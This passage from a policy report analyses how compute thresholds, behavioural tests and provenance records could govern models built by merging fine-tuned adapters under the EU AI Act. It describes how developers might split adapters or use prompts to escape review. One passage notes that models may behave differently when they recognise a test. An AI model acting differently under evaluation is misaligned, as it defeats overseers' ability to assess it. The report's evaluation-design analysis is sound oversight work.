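*Trajectory Soup* (2026), a study of averaging separately trained versions of a model, explains some of the limits. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the versions share, and if the versions differ too much, the merged model can be worse than the individual versions. With a fixed amount of compute, training more versions also means a shorter training run for each.

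But the sum can be a fair measure when one developer plans the merge. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) trained models that handle both images and text. They measured how each dataset would change the model's weights and put datasets that pulled in conflicting directions into different groups. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group, without communication between copies, and averaged the copies once at the end. On a 3-billion-parameter model and 136 tasks, the merged model averaged 57.0 on eight tests, compared with 54.3 for one model trained on everything with the same number of tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, merging matched or beat joint training in three repetitions.

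These models are far smaller than those that compute thresholds cover, so the result may not hold for larger models. But it shows that splitting need not waste any compute. The method requires the developer to divide the data before training, which would leave evidence of a common plan.

A regulator could respond to the objection by discounting merged compute, but a general discount would reward splitting. If the largest adapter counted in full and the others at half, five adapters of 30 units would count as 90 and escape review, while a single run of 150 would not. Limiting the discount to adapters from unconnected people would be safer, because the evidence that merging adds little is strongest there. Overcounting also matters less if the threshold only selects models for a closer look, since it then leads to an unnecessary review, while undercounting may mean that nobody examines the model.

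### Missing figures from other developers

Someone who merges downloaded adapters often cannot find out how much compute went into them. A regulator could set a default compute figure for such adapters, much as the EU sets substitute thresholds for base models whose compute is unknown.

The default could be set high without affecting many hobbyists. The regulator could assume that every undocumented adapter was trained on a billion tokens, a hundred times the modest dataset considered earlier. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, would then need 7,500 such adapters to reach one third of its original training compute. A hobbyist combining five adapters would not need to ask anyone for training figures.

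However, a default creates a loophole for large developers. A company that trained an adapter on 100 billion tokens would benefit from withholding the figure, because the adapter would then count as only one billion. The default should therefore be available only to people who did not train the adapter and have no connection to whoever did. Publishers could also make the default unnecessary by adding one line next to the download that states the number of training tokens.

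Thomson Reuters showed that a company can keep good records of its own work by publishing the number of chips, the running time and the estimated utilisation for every stage. The missing figure was Alibaba's, so an ancestry rule would depend on base model developers publishing their totals too.

### Ordinary work under a broad rule

A broad aggregation rule could burden people who pose little risk. *Beyond Training* reports the view of Williams and colleagues that voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers should come before direct regulation of those who modify models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful uses of AI with that needed for common business and academic projects. It found that thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would also significantly disrupt legitimate work.

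How serious this is depends on both the threshold and what the rule adds together. Training forty adapters for Llama 3 405B on 10 million tokens each takes about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. This is about one twenty-thousandth of the EU's one-third threshold for that model, so the publisher would stay below the threshold even under the actor rule. If each adapter used as much data as Baseten's largest clinical dataset, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, still less than a thousandth of the threshold.

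But the same forty clinical-sized adapters would together exceed the Commission's draft threshold of April 2025 by a factor of about four, though each alone would be far below it. If a legislator lowered a threshold to catch smaller modifications and also added together everything a developer trains, the rule would cover many ordinary publishers. With a low threshold, it would be better to count only adapters that people combine or have planned to combine.

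## Reviewing the combined model by what it does

Regulators could avoid adding up compute by testing the combined model and reviewing it if its behaviour has changed enough. The number of adapters, and who trained them, would then not matter. The European Commission's test of significant change allows for this, but compute is the only measure in its guidelines.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes three alternatives, two that measure a change in behaviour directly and one that predicts it with fewer resources. This study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position.

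### Comparing capability profiles

The preferred method compares what the original and modified models can do. Evaluators score each model in the four broad areas listed in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question is labelled by how much it demands in each area, and a model's scores reflect the level of demand it can handle. The scoring method comes from a companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*.

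The four scores make up a capability profile. The distance between two profiles is the total change, whether up or down:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's reasoning score from 3.5 to 4.1, lowers its attention score from 3.0 to 2.9 and leaves its other two scores unchanged. The distance is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If that exceeds the regulator's cut-off, the modified model counts as new, or meets one of several conditions for counting as new.

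Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest change, which is 0.6 in this example. They chose the sum because it covers every area and because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly.

They decline to suggest a cut-off. They consider it mostly a policy choice, and one that may need data they did not have on how many modified models each cut-off would cover. They also report no measurements of modified models, so it is unclear whether a typical adapter would change a profile slightly or a lot.

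A capability profile would miss much of the damage that fine-tuning can do to safety behaviour, because a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may be as capable as before. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. That drop could matter a great deal to patients but might barely affect four broad ability scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding scores for a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but they leave this to future work. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes combining safety benchmarks with capability tests to identify systemic risk, which would also make sense for adapters.

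### Comparing answers one by one

The other direct method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, but a simpler version uses only the chosen answers.

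For example, suppose an original and a modified model each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), for an expected agreement of about 65.3%. If the two models give the same answer to 90 questions, CAPA is about 0.71. If they give the same answer to only 70, it is about 0.13, even though their scores are identical.

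The two methods can therefore disagree. A modified model might give the same answers as the original up to a certain difficulty and then do much better on the next level, which would change its profile more than its CAPA score.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models handle so many tasks that covering them question by question would take an impractical number of benchmarks. The narrower method has an advantage for safety, since a regulator can choose questions about a particular danger. But CAPA was designed for multiple-choice tests, and many important failures, such as complying with a dangerous request, occur in free text, so a regulator would need to grade those answers separately.

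### Predicting the change from compute or data

Testing every modified model may be burdensome, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the update. To test these proxies, researchers would first apply one method, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, to several models while systematically varying the compute and data, and measure how far each capability profile moved. If a proxy predicted that distance well enough, the regulator could convert its behavioural cut-off into one for that proxy.

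The study describes this experiment but does not carry it out. It discusses proxies for fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning, pruning and quantisation, but not for merging. An equivalent experiment on merging would have to vary the adapters, their strengths and the merging method. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. The evidence on safety behaviour suggests that compute would be an especially poor predictor of changes in that behaviour.

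### Which thresholds developers can game

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare many possible criteria for deciding which modifiers to regulate. They want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people, but none of the main candidates meets all four requirements.

| Criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
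|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Poor proxy for risk |
| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Somewhat gameable, misses cheap but risky changes |
| Compute used | Easy to measure | Somewhat gameable, misses risky changes that need little compute |
| Amount of data | Easy to measure | Somewhat gameable, misses risky changes that need little data |
| Type of data | Targets some dangerous subjects | Hard to separate dangerous data from general science |
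| Gain in capability | Good proxy for some risks | Requires testing, and only after the modification |

A developer can avoid the limits on cost, compute and data by stopping just below them. Splitting the work into adapters that each stay below the limits lets the developer exceed them in total. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar problem with the rules on high-risk systems: a company might change a system's behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system. A behavioural test could treat prompts and fine-tuning alike, provided that the regulator tests the whole system. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider only the model, so their method would not cover prompts.

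Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and with duties for the original developers. Those developers would have to consider how others might modify their models, identify which modifications create unacceptable risks and build in safeguards where feasible. They could leave a safety margin for likely modifications and tell modifiers how much they can change before exceeding it. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service could monitor customers and block or check any fine-tune that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute.

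Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. Developers also cannot foresee every modification, and combinations of adapters make that much harder. The 958 public adapters that Liu and colleagues collected for one Llama model can form 458,403 pairs and about 6.7 trillion groups of five. The original developer could test the most popular adapters and perhaps a sample of merges, but would have to rely on the safety margin for the rest.

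If harm continued despite these measures, Williams and colleagues would consider regulating some modifiers directly. Their proposed test applies only if the original model is already regulated, and covers anyone who knowingly weakens the model's safeguards significantly or has other reasons to believe that a modification could create unacceptable risk. These reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. The compute threshold might initially be a tenth of the one for original developers, or 10²⁴ FLOP if theirs were 10²⁵. Modifiers who met the test would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

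Reviewing the combined model's behavior would work well against a developer who deliberately weakens a model with several small adapters, because the number and size of the adapters would not matter. It would work less well for a hobbyist who merges strangers' adapters without knowing that one of them weakens refusals. The hobbyist would have to test the model to discover the risk, but the duty to assess that risk applies only to people who already have reason to suspect it.

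In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose another combination of criteria. A modifier would normally become a provider if they used a third of the original compute or if a "consequence scan" revealed a major new risk. The scan is a structured assessment of who might be harmed and how. For example, fine-tuning on news reports about named people creates a risk of false accusations against them, while fine-tuning on ordinary machinery data usually raises no such concern. Small firms could use this scan, codes of conduct and documentation templates instead of a full compliance programme.

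A scan of the training data costs much less than extensive testing and can catch a small but obviously risky fine-tune. But it requires knowing what the data contained, and someone merging downloaded adapters often won't know. Even if they do, scanning five harmless datasets may not reveal how the merged model will behave. Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, which would be more useful for merges.

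### Which version to compare with

Suppose the regulator's cut-off is a profile distance of 1.0, and a company releases an update every month that raises the same score by 0.2. If the regulator compares each version with the previous one, the distance is always 0.2 and never triggers a review. If it compares each version with the original, the distance reaches 1.2 in the sixth month and triggers a review, so the company can't avoid review by splitting a large change into small updates.

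The regulator could instead add up the monthly distances, but this can exaggerate the change. If one update raises a score by 0.4 and the next lowers it by 0.4, the sum is 0.8 even though the profile is back where it started. Measurement errors also accumulate. Two tests of an unchanged model usually give slightly different scores, and these errors can't cancel out because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. If they add 0.05 to each monthly distance, they add 0.6 over a year, whereas a single comparison with the original would include only 0.05.

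CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators, considers the same problem for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to such a system requires a new assessment. CERRE wants routine updates to remain exempt, but raises the possibility of periodically checking whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would take less work than a full comparison at every release. However, small updates could add up to a large change between checks, and CERRE warns that even periodic checks would make compliance more burdensome.

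High-risk systems have a natural reference point, because the provider must assess them before putting them on the market. General-purpose systems usually lack one, as CERRE points out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers also update models without changing their names, so the original may no longer be available to outsiders. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models, which would let investigators check whether a fault was already in the original. If an adapter's base model is publicly available, anyone can keep a copy of that model.

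As under the ancestry rule, the regulator could treat each approved version as the new reference point, but the standard for approval should stay fixed. If the regulator allowed the refusal rate for dangerous requests to fall by five percentage points per review, a model could drop from 95% to 80% over three reviews and pass each one. With a fixed minimum of 90%, the model would fail the second review, when its rate reached 85%.

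A company could also agree on the limits in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). Retraining then needs no new submission if it follows the plan and meets the agreed criteria. This could suit a company that updates its adapters every month, provided the criteria limit the total change from the original.

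### Noise and misleading tests

Small changes in a model's behavior are hard to distinguish from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. On a test with 1,000 questions, that is an increase from four bad answers to nine, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions, it would be an increase from 40 to 90, which would be hard to explain by chance. A regulator looking for rare but serious failures therefore needs tests with many questions.

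More questions don't help if the test is misleading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions and that automated graders judged these answers unreliably. Whether fine-tuning appeared to affect safety could also depend on the benchmark or the grader. Regulators would therefore have to specify both, so that a modifier can't choose the combination that gives the best result.

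A test result also applies only to the version tested. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* makes this point about retrained models, since repeating the same training method can produce a different result. Merging by simple addition is more predictable, because the same files and strengths always produce the same weights. But changing one adapter's strength produces a different model, so the earlier test result may no longer hold.

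Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Comparing the modified model with the original does not solve this problem, because fine-tuning may change how readily the model recognises tests. A developer who knows the questions could train the model to do well on them. Keeping some questions secret and examining how the model behaves in ordinary use would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

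### A cheap test before a costly one

A full review, in which specialists look for dangerous capabilities and unusual failures, would be far too expensive for every merge. A short automatic test is much cheaper. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with about 4 for each token used to train an adapter. Giving a 500-token answer to each of the 3,202 items that Domingues and colleagues used would generate about 1.6 million tokens. This would take about 8% of the compute needed to train an adapter on 10 million tokens, regardless of the model's size. Grading the answers would take additional compute.

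Generating the answers with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 200,000 times as much as merging one rank-8 adapter. An A100 chip running at its rated speed would finish in less than two minutes. Text generation usually runs well below that speed, so the real time would be longer, but still practical for most people who can run the model at all.

A regulator could therefore require a short test first and a full review only if the results were worrying. To measure capability, it could use the method in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which combines scores on a few standard benchmarks into one measure and lets the authority set the cut-off. A separate safety test would need to cover broader misbehaviour as well as refusals. Total compute could be a third trigger. The three triggers would work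 differently in the following cases, assuming a compute limit of 100 units.

| Combined model | Total compute | Short capability test | Short safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 30-unit parts of one project | Review | Review if the gains add up | Review if safety behaviour worsens |
| Three harmless 30-unit adapters and a tiny one that weakens refusals | No review | Probably no review | Review |
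| Five strangers' 30-unit adapters that add little | Review | Probably no review | Review if safety behaviour worsens |

Compute alone would be a poor first stage because it misses the second model, while the short tests may overlook a dangerous skill that their questions don't cover. A reasonable compromise would be to require a full review if either test gave a worrying result, or if total compute exceeded a high limit, in case the tests missed something. Strangers' adapters would then rarely need a full review, because five ordinary ones use very little compute.

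False alarms could still overwhelm the regulator. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 modified versions of just four base models on Hugging Face. If a short test wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would cause 135 unnecessary full reviews. Limiting the rule to the most capable base models, following the approach of Williams and colleagues, would exclude all of these versions, because the four base models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters each.

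### Who starts the review

Someone has to run even the short test, but according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates modified versions of an open-weight model before people use them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that each release carry a notice that its safety results apply only to that version and that merging requires a new evaluation. The notice would inform people who want to act responsibly, but nobody would have to follow it.

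*SafeTune* (2026), which describes software for measuring and repairing safety damage, says the developer who did the fine-tuning is best placed to measure its effects. For a merge, the equivalent is the person who combined the adapters. That person can test the combined model without knowing how much compute went into each adapter, so a rule based on behaviour is easier to follow than one based on total compute. If the adapters are stacked, the person must test them loaded together, at the strengths used in practice.

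A developer who split the work to avoid a review has no reason to run a test that might lead to one. The original developer may also be unable to step in. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not appear to require someone who modifies another company's high-risk system to notify the original provider, and that providers often can't see how customers use their systems. A regulator can test a combined model without reconstructing its history, but only if it knows the model exists.

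## Who can tell that adapters have been combined

A rule that counts adapters together works only if somebody can see them all. The possible observers are the company whose service trains the adapters, the cloud company that rents out the chips, the website where people post models, the developer and the regulator. When a developer merges downloaded adapters on a private computer, none of the others sees it.

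### Fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes a model for customers and keeps the weights on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT-3.5 Turbo, is best placed to tell that adapters have been combined. It knows the base model, the number of tokens in each run, the account that ordered the run and the adapters that each request uses. With a limit of 100 units, it could automatically flag a customer's fourth 30-unit adapter. It can also test the combined model. It doesn't see what the customer trains elsewhere, and it may not know that two customers are working on the same project.

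Fine-tuning services for open models may let the customer download the finished adapter. The provider then knows what it trained, but not what the customer combines the adapter with.

The European Commission's guidelines do not require fine-tuning services to keep a running total of each customer's compute. A developer whose model has systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks, which could reasonably include those from the developer's own fine-tuning service. But the developer could meet this general duty without adding up any compute.

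### Cloud companies

Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' work for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, explain how a regulator could use this data. Tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network suggest a large training run. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the compute the customer used for training.

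This could work for very large adapters. Training one with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as in the earlier example of the EU's one-third threshold, would occupy 1,000 A100 chips for about three weeks even at their full rated speed. But training an adapter for Llama 3 405B on 10 million tokens takes only as much computation as one A100 performs in about 14 hours at that speed. Merging a rank-8 adapter into an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a thousandth of a second.

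Billing data also doesn't show which base model an adapter belongs to or whether anyone has merged it, and each cloud company sees only its own share of a customer's work. Regulators would have trouble obtaining the data because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which AI developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance, but the cloud companies have no legal duty to supply it.

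Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do. The revoked Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of this requirement, under which US cloud companies had to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report the training.

### Provenance records on public repositories

A provenance record documents where a model came from. For a merged model, a useful record would list the exact base model version, each adapter and the strength at which it was added, the compute or number of tokens used to train each adapter, and the training data. A regulator needs the list of adapters as well as the total compute or tokens, because two merged models may share an adapter that should count only once.

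Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, has a field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 model records there, 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed training datasets. Some of the models with no base model listed are original models that have none, but that can hardly explain most of the omissions.

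*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found better documentation in a smaller set of about 98,000 models. The documentation listed datasets for about 39% of the models and training settings for 25%. It included energy consumption, which a regulator might have used to estimate compute, for only 19 models.

Studies disagree about how many models have a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than half have none, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67%. The studies may have counted empty or automatically generated cards differently. Even when a model has a card, it may not record the model's ancestry, because cards are free text with a median length of about 240 words.

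An adapter usually comes with a configuration file that names its base model. After a merge, that file is no longer needed, and the new model's record contains only what the person who merged it chooses to write.

A complete record can be very long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the origins of several open models through public documents and found 409 earlier models, datasets and other items behind Olmo 3 Instruct, in chains of up to eight steps. Many of these contributed data rather than weights, so they would not count towards a sum of merged compute. The study found only 17 items behind DR Tulu, but warns that such counts depend on how much the developers documented.

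The AI Act puts its documentation duties on a model's provider, not on the repository that stores the file. A repository could still do a lot voluntarily, for example by requiring a base model and a token count for every adapter. It could also check those entries, since it holds the files.

### Auditing an adapter before a merge

Aharon and colleagues propose two simple checks before merging public adapters. The first is to confirm that the configuration file names the correct base model and version. The second is to multiply out the adapter's matrices and measure the total size of the update, to make sure that the adapter actually changes the model.

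They tried the checks on 80 public adapters, 40 from searches for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 40 from searches for a version of Mistral 7B. Only six passed, all for Llama. Of the 62 adapters that loaded properly, 41 had a different base model listed and 11 had almost no effect on the weights. Pass rates were also low, between 7.5% and 12.5%, in further samples for two smaller Llama models and a Qwen model.

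These figures make public adapters look worse than they are. An adapter for version 0.2 of Mistral failed because the audit was for version 0.3, but it may work well on version 0.2. The samples also came from search results, so they reflect what a user would find by searching, not the whole repository.

Some adapter records were wrong. One adapter's public page listed its base model as Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. Including this adapter in a merge caused most of the damage that Aharon and colleagues had at first attributed to merging itself. A short behavioural test did not reveal the mistake, because the adapter still produced plausible text on the wrong model. Liu and colleagues also had to discard some adapters whose dimensions did not fit their stated base model.

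The audit matters for an aggregation rule because a sum of training compute includes adapters that do nothing. An adapter with a near-zero update may have taken as many FLOP to train as a useful one. However, the audit can't fill in a missing compute figure. Aharon and colleagues also point out that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Researchers have also developed ways to identify a model's parents when the record is missing or doubtful. Most of these methods rely on the fact that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant still resembles its ancestor much more closely than it resembles a model trained from scratch.

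Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads a small sample of weights from the same positions in every model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In tests, it identified the right parent for all 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, and it made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

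The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum:

merged model ≈ α₁ × parent 1 + α₂ × parent 2 + … + αₖ × parent k

The proportions α add up to 1, and the base model can be one of the parents. For example, if someone adds five adapters at full strength, each adapted model has a proportion of 1 and the base model has −4. The same equation holds for the sampled weights, so the tool can look for the proportions that fit best. It first subtracts the base model from everything else, because models that share a base are more than 99% similar and the differences between them would otherwise be lost.

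Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated these as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parent models were nearly indistinguishable and the merging method had randomly deleted part of each update. This left too much noise for the tool to rule out an ordinary fine-tune.

The user has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a proportion of 0.44 to a grandparent, although it correctly did not classify the model as a merge. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found that earlier methods also became less accurate when none of the candidates was a parent. If an adapter was never published, an investigator may have no copy to put on the list.

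*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) presents a test designed for adapters. It measures how closely a combined update's direction matches that of each adapter in a register of known adapters. If five adapters of equal size point in unrelated directions, the cosine between each adapter and their sum is 1/√5, or about 0.45. With 30 such adapters it falls to about 0.18, so each one is harder to pick out. The experiments used image-recognition models and mainly combined adapters from different base models, which tend to point in unrelated directions. Adapters for the same task and the same base model often resemble each other, so the test could mistake one for another. Splitting one project into several adapters might well produce such similar adapters.

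*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for detecting, without test data, whether two models share an ancestor. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly in the paper's experiments, including models with a merged adapter, but the language models in these experiments had only about 30 million parameters. In a small trial with public Llama 2 models, it correctly classified all three related and all seven unrelated models. The method cannot determine which of two related models came first.

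Other studies compare how models process text. *AttnDiff* (2026) gave a merged 7-billion-parameter model similarity scores of at least 0.95 with each of its three parents. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested the same merge with its own method and got somewhat lower scores, still well above 0.5. The three parents all descend from Mistral 7B, so part of the similarity probably comes from that shared base. For models whose weights are private, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild whole family trees using only the probabilities that the models assign to given texts. Its benchmark has 25 trees.

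Repositories could run a tool like modelDNA on everything they receive. Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month in early 2025, and at two minutes each, about five computers running continuously could have checked them all. Errors would be the larger problem. With no false matches in 107 comparisons, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean up to about 3,000 wrong matches a month if each model were compared only once. None of these methods is reliable against someone who disguises a model's origin, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe their results as statistical consistency, not proof.

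Ancestry inference can suggest which adapters went into a model and in what proportions, but not how many tokens each was trained on, which is the most important number for an aggregation rule. It is therefore more useful for checking a declared list of parents than for replacing one.

### The developer's own records

A company that trains its own adapters can know everything a regulator would ask for. Thomson Reuters, for example, published the compute for each stage of its work. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to give this information to the AI Office on request.

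For modifiers, the duty may start too late. In the earlier example of adapters that each use 10% of the original compute, the company becomes a provider only with the fourth, even if the regulator adds them together. It then needs figures for the first three, which it may not have kept. A duty to keep simple records would have to begin well below the threshold.

### Checks on declared and undeclared training

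Erben and colleagues consider two ways a provider might break the reporting rules: declaring too little compute for a model, or not declaring a model at all.

To check a declared figure, a regulator could compare an estimate based on chips and running time with one based on parameters and tokens, and perhaps a third based on energy use. If two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, the regulator could ask the provider to explain the gap. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison can't show whether a modification used 30% or 40% of the original compute. It would also miss an adapter that the provider left out of every estimate, because the estimates would still agree.

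To find undeclared training, regulators could identify the cloud companies' largest customers and map large computing clusters, using public announcements, reporting requirements, satellite images or energy data. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips. Looking for large clusters is a sensible way to find companies training the largest models, but training or merging ordinary adapters doesn't require one.

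Some checks apply to both problems. Regulators could estimate a model's compute from its test scores, since larger training runs generally produce higher scores. These estimates would be unreliable for fine-tuned models, because a small amount of well-chosen training can raise a score sharply. Special hardware could record what each chip does, but the technology isn't ready and would need worldwide cooperation.

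Whistleblowers may be the most useful source of evidence of deliberate splitting. An employee might know that five adapters were part of one plan even if neither the weights nor the cloud bills showed it.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

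The AI Office's power to evaluate models may be its most useful one for merged adapters, because the Office could test how the combined model behaves even if nobody knows how much compute went into it. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and how developers monitor use of their models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.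 If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

Euractiv's list of subjects does not include modified models, although a developer answering the question about monitoring could describe how it supervises its fine-tuning customers. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So enforcement has so far concentrated on developers the Commission already knows.

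Finding an unknown modifier is harder. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models are directed at providers, but whether someone who merged several adapters is a provider may depend on the figures the Office wants. The Office may have to rely on others to come forward. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider.

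Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If 160 people had to review every model posted on Hugging Face, each would receive more than 600 a month at the early 2025 posting rate.

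### Hosted and downloadable models

What outsiders can see depends mainly on whether the base model's weights are available to download.

| Situation | What the fine-tuning service sees | What the cloud company sees | What the repository sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer trains five adapters through one service and uses them there | Every training run and the combination | Only the service's overall computer use | Nothing |
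| A company trains five very large adapters on rented chips and merges them | Nothing | A large amount of computation, but not its purpose | Nothing, unless the company posts the model |
| A hobbyist merges five downloaded adapters and posts the result | Nothing | Nothing useful | The merged model, and its parents if the hobbyist names them |
| Someone merges five downloaded adapters on a private computer | Nothing | Nothing | At most, the downloads |

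A regulator could require a service that hosts a model to add up each customer's adapters, and the service would already have the records to do so. For downloadable models, the same rule would depend on the person who merges the adapters, because downloading five adapters doesn't show that anyone combined them.

Some merges that nobody can see would fall outside the EU's rules anyway, because nobody places the combined model on the market. Anyone who sells access to a merged model has to make it available to customers, so a regulator can find and test it. The hospital group is a more difficult case because the rules might cover its internal use of five stacked adapters, but outsiders would have no combined model to examine unless the hospital, or someone who works there, told them about it.
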